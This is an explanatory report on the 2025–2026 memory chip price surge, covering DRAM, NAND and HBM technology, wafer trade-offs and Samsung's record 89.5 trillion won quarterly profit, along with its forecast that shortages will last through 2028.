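# Samsung's 2026 forecast of a memory chip shortage through 2028, and its record profits

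## Memory chips, their makers, and why AI servers strain the supply

On 30 July 2026 Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that sells the most memory chips, reported a record operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax) of 89.5 trillion won for April to June. Kim (2026), writing for the Associated Press, converted this to about $62 billion. The same day Samsung's executives told analysts that the memory shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the call. Nearly every phone, computer and server needs memory chips, so the forecast mattered to anyone planning to buy one and to companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI).

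### DRAM, NAND and HBM

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is a computer's working memory, where the processor keeps whatever it is using. Most people call it RAM. A DRAM chip holds each bit (a one or a zero) as a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second unless the chip refreshes it, so the contents vanish when the power goes off. Servers and PCs mostly use a standard type, DDR5, on plug-in modules. Phones use a lower-power type, LPDDR.

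NAND flash memory keeps its data without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, and is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a different package. The manufacturer grinds the chips thin, stacks them and connects them with through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes running vertically through each chip. According to TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026), this packaging has become a tighter limit on AI memory than the shrinking of memory cells. The stack sits right beside the AI processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and has a very wide connection to it. The industry calls all other DRAM conventional.

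HBM gets its speed from the width of that connection. HBM4, the generation that makers began selling in volume in 2026, has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as the generation before it. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts the speed of each line at more than 11 gigabits a second, which works out at about 2.8 terabytes a second for a stack. He gives a rounder figure of more than 2.0 terabytes a second, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for a stack of the older HBM3E and 0.05 to 0.1 for a DDR5 module. This speed matters because a language model writes its text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and the processor has to read through the model's parameters again for each new token. Reading 20 gigabytes of parameters takes a hundredth of a second at 2 terabytes a second, but at least a fifth of a second from a single DDR5 module.

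An AI server contains all of these. HBM supplies data to the GPUs. Conventional DRAM is used by the central processors (CPUs), which prepare data, distribute work and run ordinary software, and SSDs store the models and files. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by the chip-industry newsletter writer mkwsemiconductors, points out that most of the memory bits in advanced AI data-center systems are still DDR5, although HBM gets most of the attention.

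### Why AI agents need ordinary memory as well

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools to search the web, query databases or run code. The model runs on GPUs, but the tools mostly run on CPUs, which need their own DRAM. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chip company Nvidia, used a speech in Taipei on 31 May 2026 to present a CPU for managing agents, running their tools and handling their databases.

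According to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), AI data centers used to install four GPUs for every CPU but now install about two, and the ratio is still moving towards one to one. Each CPU socket in the racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 platform, has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

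Agents also produce more data to store. While a model works through a long task, the server saves intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. If a model saves a third of a megabyte per token, a session of 100,000 tokens fills about 33 gigabytes, and a server may have many sessions open. HBM is too scarce to hold all of this data. Operators can move the caches of idle sessions to conventional DRAM and then to SSDs, and some now run storage servers only for this purpose. On Samsung's July call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, its head of memory sales, Jaejune Kim, named those servers as one source of rising SSD demand. Samsung expected server SSDs to make up more than 60% of its NAND sales in 2026, up more than 20 percentage points from 2025.

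Revenue figures suggest the same thing. In the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), HBM revenue was nearly double that of a year earlier, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional DRAM grew faster, according to Counterpoint data reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The fall is partly due to price rather than quantity. HBM contract prices move less than those of other DRAM, so when prices rise steeply, HBM's share of revenue falls even if its share of bits stays the same. Counterpoint also expects servers to bring in 56% of all memory revenue in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, according to Bloomingbit, though part of that increase may also be due to price rather than quantity.

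The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expected their total capital spending to rise by half in 2027. If both estimates hold, the companies' spending on memory will more than double that year, partly because of higher prices.

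### Who makes the chips

Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM and practically all of its HBM. The latest DRAM market shares come from a TrendForce release of 1 December 2026, published in TechPowerUp's *Global DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 24.5% QoQ in 3Q26*. The most recent complete HBM shares, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), run only through the second quarter.

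| Share of revenue | DRAM, July–September 2026 (TechPowerUp) | HBM, April–June 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | HBM, April–June 2025 (Counterpoint Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 33% | 15% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | 50% | 64% |
| Micron | 20.6% | 18% | 21% |

The three together took about 87% of DRAM revenue. Most of the rest went to smaller Asian producers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China, which had 9% according to Counterpoint. Press reports sometimes give the big three a lower combined share. *Planning to buy a new phone?* (Gangwar, 2026) puts it at "nearly 75%" of the world's RAM supply, well below either research firm's figure.

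Since these are shares of revenue, a company that raises its prices faster than its rivals gains share without shipping more chips. Higher prices accounted for much of the 43.4% rise in SK hynix's DRAM revenue from the second quarter to the third. According to TrendForce, SK hynix had the fastest price growth of the three companies because it raised prices steeply for cloud customers.

Samsung's gain in HBM has more to do with the product. Buyers such as Nvidia test each maker's HBM for months before accepting deliveries, and Samsung's HBM4 was the first to pass, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 23 June. An interface problem delayed SK hynix's mass production to the third quarter, and the company used the capacity for DDR5 and LPDDR5 in the meantime. Samsung told analysts in July that its HBM share in the second half of the year would roughly match its DRAM share.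 Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, expects Samsung to be the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

### How a producer gets more bits

Chipmakers build their chips on wafers, discs of silicon that pass through hundreds of steps in a chip factory, or fab, before a saw cuts them into individual chips. Output in bits is a simple product:

bits = wafers × chips per wafer × bits per chip × yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer carries 1,000 chips of 16 gigabits each and 90% of them work. That wafer gives 14,400 gigabits, or 1.8 terabytes, which is only a little more than the DRAM that goes with one CPU socket in a Vera Rubin rack. (The numbers are round ones for illustration, but a real DDR5 wafer is of that order.)

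A producer can raise any of the factors. Improving yield costs the least because the wafers and machines are already there, but a mature product has little room to improve. Raising its yield from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to output. A newer manufacturing process makes the memory cells smaller, so each wafer holds more bits. This has been the industry's main source of growth for decades, and Samsung's Jaejune Kim was referring to it in July when he said that a larger share of advanced processes would improve "bit productivity". Switching a line to a new process interrupts production while machines are replaced or added, and yield usually starts low.

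To make more wafers, a producer needs more machines and enough cleanroom, the dust-free floor space inside a fab, to hold them. If an existing fab has spare cleanroom, the producer can order equipment and install it there. If not, it has to construct a building first, and Samsung expects more than three years to pass between the start of construction and the first wafers. In a December 2025 earnings call, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company was getting the most out of its current sites, moving to newer processes and investing in new cleanroom (MarketBeat, 2025). Samsung likes to build cleanroom early and add machines later, as demand becomes clearer, so that it has space ready if orders come and can hold back spending on equipment if they don't.

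Each quarter, producers and analysts report bit shipments, the amount of memory sold measured in bits. Revenue divided by bits gives the average selling price per bit. Shipments and prices can move in opposite directions, so record revenue is a poor guide to how much more memory reached customers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Micron shipped about 4% fewer bits of DRAM than in the quarter before, at prices about 17% higher, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Together these changes imply revenue growth of about 12%, which matches the actual increase. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that worldwide NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026 on 6% more bits, which implies that the average price rose about 16%.

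### Why HBM takes more of each wafer

Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM and conventional DRAM are made on the same production lines, so a wafer used for one can't be used for the other. A wafer of HBM also yields fewer bits, because part of each chip's area is taken up by vertical vias and the circuits that drive its very wide connection. Stacking then wastes some good chips, since one bad layer can spoil the rest of the stack. If a stack has twelve layers and each is added without damage 99% of the time, only about 89% of stacks survive (0.99¹²). At 98% per layer, about 78% survive.

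Otto reports that Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation. In August his colleague Sumit Sadana put the ratio at three to one for HBM3E and nearly four to one for HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). That places HBM4 between the two. Both men were talking about Micron's production, and the ratio at Samsung or SK hynix may differ.

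Suppose a producer has 100 wafers, all making conventional DRAM, and each wafer yields one unit of bits. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM at the lower figure of three to one, the remaining 80 wafers yield 80 units and the 20 HBM wafers yield 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. Total output drops from 100 units to about 87, although the factory is as busy as before. Buyers of PC, phone and server memory face a larger loss, because the supply available to them falls by a fifth, from 100 units to 80. In general, if a share *h* of the wafers goes to HBM and HBM takes *r* times the wafer area per bit, total output falls to 1 − *h*(1 − 1/*r*) of what it was.

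A worse ratio reduces total output most when customers still want the same amount of HBM. At four to one, those 6.7 units of HBM would take about 27 wafers instead of 20, leaving 73 wafers for everything else and a total output of about 80 units. Each new generation of HBM can therefore take wafers away from conventional DRAM even if AI companies order no more memory than before. Denser manufacturing processes put more bits on each wafer, which is one reason total bit shipments have kept growing.

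The ratio also affects which kind of memory producers prefer to make. At three to one, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as conventional DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. For years HBM's price premium drew capacity towards it. By 2026 conventional DRAM had become so expensive that its price per gigabit had passed that of HBM, according to Bloomingbit. In late October Hwang put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit, with HBM4 on its way to $4, according to TechRadar. Even at $4, a wafer of HBM4 would earn at most two-thirds as much as one of conventional DRAM, and it costs more to process. Producers still make HBM, partly because they have signed contracts for it. Samsung says it keeps a balance between the two regardless of which is more profitable. But high DRAM prices mean that HBM is no longer the only product drawing wafers away from other uses. Moving wafers from HBM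 back to conventional DRAM would ease the shortage of ordinary memory, but it would leave less HBM for the AI processors that cannot run without it.

### Contract prices, spot prices and the memory cycle

Memory has two main prices. Large buyers such as PC makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with the producer, usually for a quarter at a time. Traders and smaller firms buy small lots for immediate delivery at the spot price, which changes daily. Most memory is sold under contract. The spot price reacts faster, so people in the industry watch it for hints about the next contract prices, but the spot market is small enough that a few nervous buyers or a trader clearing out stock can move the price considerably. Large customers have recently begun signing multi-year supply agreements, which, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, makes them less dependent on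 the spot market and may reduce price swings.

Those swings have been severe, partly because demand for phones, PCs or servers can jump or collapse within a couple of quarters, while a new fab takes years to build. When memory is short and profits are high, every producer has reason to build, and none can know how much capacity the others will add. The new capacity may then come online all at once, after demand has fallen. Prices fall, producers stop investing, and when demand recovers there is too little capacity again.

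High fixed costs make gluts worse. Most of the cost of a memory chip is the fab and its machines, which the producer has already paid for. As long as the price covers materials, power and other running expenses, a producer does better to sell below full cost than to stand idle, so output continues long after the price has fallen below that level. DDR5 chips from different makers also do the same job, so buyers in a glut can make producers compete on price.

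The last downturn, in 2022 and 2023, followed this course. People had bought PCs and phones in great numbers during the pandemic and then stopped, and customers ran down their stocks of chips instead of ordering more. Samsung's second quarter of 2023 gives an idea of the damage. Its sales were 22% lower than a year earlier and its operating profit was 95% lower, at 668.5 billion won, with a loss of more than 4 trillion won in the semiconductor division, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Q2 Operating Profit 668.5 Billion KRW...Improved from Q1*. Those percentages imply that sales had dropped by about 17 trillion won and profit by about 13 trillion. In other words, costs fell by less than a quarter of the lost revenue, and the rest came out of profit. (These are totals for the whole company, phones and televisions included.)

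Producers responded by cutting output and delaying investment, and Samsung's DRAM business was profitable again by the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Quartr's *Samsung Electronics (005930) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. The profit Samsung announced on 30 July 2026 was about 134 times its profit in the same quarter three years earlier.

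## How prices and Samsung's profits rose from mid-2025 to June 2026

Most of that increase came within a single year. Samsung's operating profit in the second quarter of 2025 was 4.7 trillion won, 55% less than a year earlier and its lowest in six quarters, according to The Star's *Samsung Q2 profit drops 55% on weak AI chip sales, China curbs* (2025). Only about 0.4 trillion won of it came from the chip division, which includes memory, chip design and the foundry business (making chips to other companies' designs). The division's sales had grown since the first quarter, but its profit had fallen for four quarters in a row, according to The Asia Business Daily.

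### April to June 2025: late HBM and unsold stock

Samsung's HBM added little to second-quarter earnings because it took longer than expected to pass Nvidia's quality tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Posts Q2 Operating Profit of 4.6 Trillion Won*. HBM shipments, measured in bits, grew 30% from the previous quarter, according to the *Q2 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (31 July 2025), but from a low base.

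US export limits hurt the foundry business more than memory. Samsung (2025) reported that restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China had forced it to write down foundry inventory, and that its older foundry lines were running well below capacity. The Asia Business Daily reported that the foundry business lost more than 2 trillion won in the quarter. If so, the rest of the chip division must have earned at least 2.4 trillion won, and memory did better than the division's total suggested.

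Samsung also wrote down unsold memory. When a company expects to sell its stock for less than it cost to make, it records the difference as a loss immediately. If a batch of chips cost 100 won to make and is likely to sell for 70, the company records a loss of 30 now. If the market recovers and the batch sells for 90, it then records a profit of 20, although it lost 10 on the batch overall. The write-down therefore lowers profit in the current quarter and raises it when the chips are sold, which explains some of Samsung's rebound in the following months.

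The market had begun to recover while Samsung was still taking these losses. Jaejune Kim, the head of memory sales, told analysts on the July 2025 call that Samsung had started the quarter expecting its average price for conventional DRAM to drop by around 5%. It rose by a few percent. Kim said the change came in the middle of the quarter, when supplies of GPUs improved and AI companies began ordering more memory to go with them.

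Prices rose most for DDR4 and LPDDR4X, the older types of PC, server and phone memory. Producers were moving their lines to newer processes and making less of the older memory, and customers who still needed it worried about future supply. Because most customers negotiate prices once a quarter, Kim expected the increases to show up more fully in Samsung's results from the third quarter. Samsung's DRAM inventory had also fallen below normal.

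### July to December 2025: stocks run out

In the third quarter, operating profit rose to 12.2 trillion won, including 7.0 trillion from chips. Samsung (2025) credited higher prices, growing HBM3E sales and much smaller one-off costs such as write-downs. The chip division's profit rose by 6.6 trillion won from the previous quarter while its revenue rose by 5.2 trillion, so at least 1.4 trillion of the improvement came from lower costs. The foundry business also contributed to this because it had fewer one-off losses and used more of its capacity.

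Samsung's position in HBM was also improving. By the end of October, it was selling HBM3E to "all related customers", according to the release, and had sent HBM4 samples to the most important ones. It had also almost caught up with SK hynix in total DRAM revenue, with $13.5 billion in the third quarter against SK hynix's $13.75 billion, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

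DRAM prices rose sharply in the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported in late November that producers had almost no DRAM left in stock. Until then, they had been able to meet some of the extra demand from inventory. Now they could sell only what their fabs produced, and buyers bid against each other for it.

TrendForce initially underestimated how much prices would rise in the fourth quarter. It first expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 8–13%, then raised its forecast to 18–23% at the end of October in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). A month later it forecast a 45–55% rise, but that figure included HBM. Conventional DRAM contract prices actually rose 45–50%, according to figures that I-Connect007 published in February.

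Cloud companies caused much of this. They had begun adding large numbers of ordinary servers alongside their AI servers and were willing to pay more than other buyers. American cloud companies were also reserving future capacity, which forced everyone else to accept higher prices for what remained, according to TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). Cloud companies and server makers in North America and China were still negotiating annual supply agreements in January.

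Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that producers were giving their newest processes and any additional capacity to server and AI memory. PC and phone makers got less memory partly because of HBM and, increasingly, because of server DRAM. TrendForce had already predicted in October that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026.

Samsung benefited unusually well from the price increases, partly because it was behind in HBM. Its average DRAM price rose about 40% in the fourth quarter, compared with about 25% for SK hynix, which sold more HBM. Micron's price rose even less because it had settled its contracts earlier than the Korean companies, when prices were lower. Samsung shipped only slightly more bits than in the third quarter but regained first place in the DRAM market, with 36% of revenue.

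Samsung's operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 20.1 trillion won, which brought the total for the year to 43.6 trillion. The chip division earned 16.4 trillion won of the quarter's profit (Samsung, 2026), which Digital Today (2026) calculated as 82%.

### January to March 2026: prices nearly double

At the start of 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter. On 2 February it raised the forecast to 90–95% in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). PC sales at the end of 2025 had been better than expected, and even the largest PC makers, which had already been promised supplies, were running down their stocks. TrendForce expected PC memory prices to more than double in the quarter and server and phone memory prices to rise by about 90%, all of which would be record increases.

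The forecast was again a little low. Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). Samsung's average DRAM price, including HBM, rose by a little over 90%, and its DRAM revenue rose by 93.4% in dollars. Since price and revenue rose by similar amounts, Samsung could not have shipped much more DRAM than in the previous quarter.

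NAND prices also rose steeply. Orders far exceeded what the fabs could produce, and producers were converting some NAND lines to DRAM because DRAM earned more. Samsung's average NAND price rose by more than 85%, well above the 55–60% increase that TrendForce had forecast for contract prices across the market.

Samsung's operating profit for the quarter was 57.2 trillion won, more than in all of 2025. Analysts had expected 38.1 trillion on average, according to The Financial News (2026). Chips accounted for 53.7 trillion of the profit (Samsung, 2026). The figures below are from the company's quarterly releases, in trillions of won. The margin is the chip division's profit divided by its revenue.

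| Quarter | Operating profit, whole group | Operating profit, chips | Revenue, chips | Margin, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 1% |
| July–September 2025 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 33.1 | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 44.0 | 37% |
| January–March 2026 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 66% |

From the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the chip division's revenue grew by 37.7 trillion won and its profit by 37.3 trillion, so about 99% of the additional revenue was profit. The fabs made roughly as much DRAM as before, at roughly the same cost, but customers paid nearly twice the price for it. The reverse happened in 2023, when prices fell.

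Samsung's HBM business recovered, but it contributed surprisingly little to the record profit. In February Samsung became the first company to begin mass-production sales of HBM4, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. But HBM brought in only 3.3 trillion won of the quarter's 52.1 trillion won in DRAM revenue, or about 6%, according to *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026). HBM revenue was 8.6% lower than analysts had expected.

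HBM was less profitable than conventional DRAM partly because of the timing of price negotiations. Producers and customers agree HBM prices a year at a time because the producer has to prepare packaging lines in advance (Seok, 2026), whereas conventional DRAM was repriced every quarter. HBM prices for 2026 therefore did not rise with the surge, and TrendForce reports that they declined. Samsung expected the difference in profitability to narrow sharply in 2027.

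High memory prices also cost Samsung money, because it is one of the world's largest phone makers. Profit in its mobile and network business fell 35% from a year earlier to 2.8 trillion won, and profit in its display business, which sells screens to other phone makers, fell 20% to 0.4 trillion won, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). Both declines were small compared with the gain in chip profit.

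### The call of 30 April 2026

Samsung published its first-quarter results on 30 April. On the usual analyst call that day, Kim said that supply fell far short of demand and that "our demand fulfillment rate is now at a record low", as translated in PC Gamer's *Our demand fulfillment rate is now at a record low* (2026). Customers who feared a shortage were already placing orders for 2027, though they had not ordered so far ahead in earlier years. Kim said that, based on those orders alone, the gap between supply and demand would be wider in 2027 than in 2026. He expected AI to keep demand growing, while the time needed to build new fabs would limit supply "for the time being".

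The shortage would ease little in the short run. Samsung expected to ship only about 5% more bits of DRAM in the second quarter than in the first, and even less growth in NAND, where it had run down its stocks. It planned to keep prioritizing servers. It also promised a sharp increase in capital spending, and expected its combined research and capital budgets to exceed 110 trillion won for the first time in 2026, according to The Investor's *HBM revenue seen growing more than threefold in 2026* (2026). Seok notes that the company did not say how much capacity it would add, or when.

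Samsung had sold all of its HBM capacity for 2026. It expected HBM revenue to more than triple that year, with HBM4 making up over half of it from the third quarter onward. It planned to send customers the first HBM4E samples by the end of June.

Samsung also announced that it had signed binding multiyear contracts with some customers, but it did not name them or disclose the terms. Such contracts were new for its memory business. According to Jin and Yang, Samsung's contracts were still quarterly or annual at the shareholders' meeting in March, where Jun, the executive in charge of chips, argued that longer ones would even out the industry's peaks and troughs.

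An immediate risk was a strike that Samsung's unions had called for 21 May to 7 June, demanding 15% of operating profit with no upper limit. The finance chief, Park Soon-cheol, told analysts that the company would keep production going within the limits of the law. Samsung had warned a court of "astronomical damage" if the strike went ahead, according to a union spokesperson quoted by Reuters.

The warning about 2027 may overstate the shortage, because the fulfillment rate is the share of the memory customers ask for that Samsung can deliver, and customers may ask for more than they need. A buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to order twice as much, which lowers the rate even if nobody needs more memory. There were signs of this in February, when TrendForce reported that SSD buyers were stockpiling and that DRAM producers had to judge customers' "actual demand" before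 deciding who got what. On the other hand, 2027 was still eight months away, and many customers had presumably not ordered yet. The multiyear contracts are better evidence than the early orders, because a buyer bound by a contract takes a risk by asking for too much.

In April, Samsung had not yet given a forecast for 2028. Its comparison covered only 2026 and 2027, and it did not quantify the gap in either year. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026) reported that Samsung expected significant shortages "through at least 2027", which left open when they would end. An analyst could have guessed from the time it takes to build a fab that supply would be tight in 2028 too.

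### Prices from April to June 2026

Prices kept rising through the spring, though more slowly than in the winter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast at the end of March that contract prices would rise another 58–63% for conventional DRAM and 70–75% for NAND. By then high prices were discouraging some buyers. TrendForce had lowered its estimate of demand from PC makers, and some cheap consumer devices sold for less than the cost of their memory. Prices still rose because producers also cut shipments to PC makers and kept moving capacity to servers and HBM.

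Phone makers faced some of the largest increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) put the rise for LPDDR4X at 70–75% or more. Samsung appeared to be asking for the whole increase at once, while SK hynix was raising prices in smaller steps.

If the DRAM forecast was right, contract prices for conventional DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 were 4.4 to 4.8 times what they had been three quarters earlier. Memory that cost a PC maker $100 in the summer of 2025 would have cost about $280 to $300 that winter and $440 to $480 the following spring.

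Second-quarter revenue fits the forecast reasonably well. According to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), the DRAM industry took in $154.7 billion, 59.5% more than in the first quarter, though the number of bits shipped grew only modestly. I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* put revenue a year earlier at $31.6 billion. Prices were still rising even for the older memory in which the surge began. Nanya and Winbond, two Taiwanese companies that make DDR4 and DDR3, increased their revenue by 68% and 76% respectively in a single quarter by selling to customers the big three no longer had the capacity to serve.

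## Samsung's second-quarter results of 30 July 2026

Samsung gained far more from the same prices. Samsung (2026) reported revenue of 171.5 trillion won and an operating profit of 89.5 trillion for April to June, up from 74.6 trillion and 4.7 trillion a year earlier. The previous quarterly records, 133.9 trillion and 57.2 trillion, were only three months old, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics posts Q2 profit of $62 bil., up nearly 20-fold* (2026). Samsung earned more than twice as much in the quarter as in all of 2025. It also earned more than Nvidia's $53.5 billion for February to April, according to Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Earns 89.2 Trillion Won from Semiconductors Alone in Second Quarter* (2026).

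Samsung had already published estimates of 171 trillion won in revenue and 89.4 trillion won in operating profit on 7 July, according to 강 (2026), in *성과급 떼니 실질 영업익 '100조'···삼성전자, AI 초호황 새 역사(종합)*. On 30 July it added the results of each business, and its executives described prices and shipments on the analyst call.

### Nearly all of the profit came from chips

The figures below are in trillions of won. Those for Harman, Samsung's car electronics and audio subsidiary, come from *삼성전자, 2분기 영업익 89.5조…반도체가 89.2조 벌었다* (권, 2026), and the rest come from Samsung's release.

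| Business | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 127.5 | 89.2 | 70% |
| Phones and networks | 33.2 | −0.7 | −2% |
| Televisions and appliances | 14.5 | slight loss | about 0% |
| Displays | 7.5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Harman | 4.6 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Whole group | 171.5 | 89.5 | 52% |

The chip division made an operating profit of 89.2 trillion won on sales of 127.5 trillion, a margin of 70%. That was about 99.7% of the group's operating profit of 89.5 trillion won. Displays and Harman together earned 1.1 trillion won, but the device division, which sells phones, network equipment, televisions and appliances, lost 0.8 trillion.

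The revenues in the table add up to about 187 trillion won, about 16 trillion more than the group total. The difference is presumably sales between parts of Samsung, such as memory and screens for its own phones, which companies leave out of group totals.

Memory must have earned nearly all of the chip division's profit. The foundry business was still losing money, although its head of sales, Sukchae Kang, told analysts that it could become profitable "in the near term".

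Nam wrote that the division's profit had risen more than 220-fold from a year earlier, while Deccan Chronicle's *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026), a Reuters story, reported a rise of more than 250-fold. The year-earlier profit was only about 0.4 trillion won, so rounding it slightly changes the multiple a lot. The first quarter of 2026 is a more useful comparison. The division's profit had risen 66% since then, from 53.7 trillion won, and its margin had risen from 66% to 70%.

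### Prices rose much more than shipments

On the call, Samsung (2026) gave rough ranges for the changes from the first quarter. DRAM bit shipments grew by a low-teens percentage, and the average selling price rose by a mid-40s percentage. NAND shipments grew by a low single-digit percentage, and the average price rose by a high-60s percentage. The revenue growth estimates in the table assume shipment and price increases of 12% and 45% for DRAM, and 2% and 68% for NAND.

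| | Bits shipped | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | × 1.12 | × 1.45 | × 1.62 |
| NAND | × 1.02 | × 1.68 | × 1.71 |

Selling 12% more DRAM at first-quarter prices would have raised Samsung's DRAM revenue by 12%, and selling the first-quarter volume at second-quarter prices would have raised it by 45%. The remaining 5 points of growth come from charging the higher price on the additional bits. Price alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in DRAM revenue and about 95% of the growth in NAND revenue. Other values within Samsung's ranges give similar shares.

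Samsung's DRAM revenue in the first quarter was 52.1 trillion won, so growth of 62% would have added about 32 trillion won, or roughly 70% of the chip division's total revenue increase. Price had an even larger effect on profit, because the additional chips cost money to make.

DRAM shipments grew by more than the 5% or so that Samsung had expected in April. Jaejune Kim, its head of memory sales, said that shipments of both DRAM and NAND were the highest ever and that stocks of both were now very low. Some of the additional chips may therefore have come from inventory, and Samsung could not repeat that part of the growth without first rebuilding its stocks.

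The size of the DRAM price rise is somewhat uncertain. *Samsung*, a note by the investment research firm Morningstar, gives a figure of 42%, below the 48% the firm had forecast. A 42% rise would mean DRAM revenue grew 59% instead of 62%, which does not change the conclusion about price and volume. Before the call, Money Today reported that Samsung had raised its average DRAM contract price by only about 30%.

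All of these are well below the 58–63% market-wide rise in conventional DRAM contract prices that TrendForce forecast in March. Samsung's average also includes HBM, whose prices are set annually, but HBM was only about 6% of DRAM revenue in the first quarter, so it can explain only a few points of the gap. If HBM prices had stayed the same while all other DRAM rose 60%, the average would still have risen by about 56%. Morningstar suspects that long-term supply agreements, which reduce short-term price swings, covered more of Samsung's sales than it had assumed. TrendForce's forecast may also have been too high.

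### The exchange rate and the staff bonus

Samsung sells much of its memory in dollars and pays many of its costs in won, so a stronger dollar raises its profit. Its finance chief, Park Soon-cheol, told analysts that the stronger dollar had added about 3.1 trillion won to operating profit compared with the first quarter, mainly in chips and displays. The group's profit grew by 32.3 trillion won over the same period, so the exchange rate accounts for almost a tenth of the increase.

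Bonuses reduced profit by a larger amount. The special bonus for chip staff is 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*. Samsung plans to pay it in its own shares in spring 2027 if shareholders agree. Employees may sell a third of the shares immediately but must hold another third for a year and the rest for two. 박 calculates that a memory employee with a salary of just over 80 million won would receive about 750 million won before tax if Samsung's profit for the year is about 370 trillion won.

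A company has to record the cost of a bonus like this as its staff earn it, even if it pays them much later. Samsung recorded nothing in the first quarter because it was still negotiating with its unions. In the second quarter it recorded the bonus for the whole first half, which Park put at around 10.5% of operating profit. The chip division earned 142.9 trillion won in those six months, so the bonus was about 15 trillion won. About 5.6 trillion of that belonged to the first quarter, so that quarter had looked more profitable than it was.

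Only part of the 15 trillion came out of second-quarter profit. The wages of people who make chips are part of the chips' cost, which a company deducts from profit when it sells them. If a worker earns a bonus for making a wafer in June and Samsung sells the chips in August, the bonus is included in inventory at the end of June and lowers third-quarter profit. Park said this was why the second-quarter expense was smaller than the total bonus, but he didn't give the amount.

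Korean reporters had estimated the bonus expense when the preliminary figures came out. 강 put operating profit without the bonus at about 100 trillion won, and 홍, 이 and 박 (2026) put it at 106 trillion in *삼성전자, 2Q 성과급 충당금 빼면 영업익 '106조'…글로벌 빅테크 1위 '대기록'*. These estimates imply expenses of about 11 trillion and 17 trillion won. The higher one is hard to reconcile with the division's accounts. Its total costs (revenue minus operating profit) rose by 10.3 trillion won from the first quarter to the second, from 28.0 trillion to 38.3 trillion. A bonus expense of 17 trillion would mean that other costs had fallen by more than 6 trillion won while Samsung was shipping more chips. 강's estimate is closer, but it still implies that other costs did not rise, so the true expense may have been lower.

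Some of the bonus expense was probably recorded under research and development, where spending rose from 11 trillion won to a record 16 trillion won in a single quarter. Research engineers also earn bonuses, and their pay generally isn't included in the cost of inventory.

The chip division's revenue grew by 45.8 trillion won and its profit by 35.5 trillion won. The profit increase was 78% of the revenue increase, down from about 99% in the first quarter. The bonus helps explain the drop.

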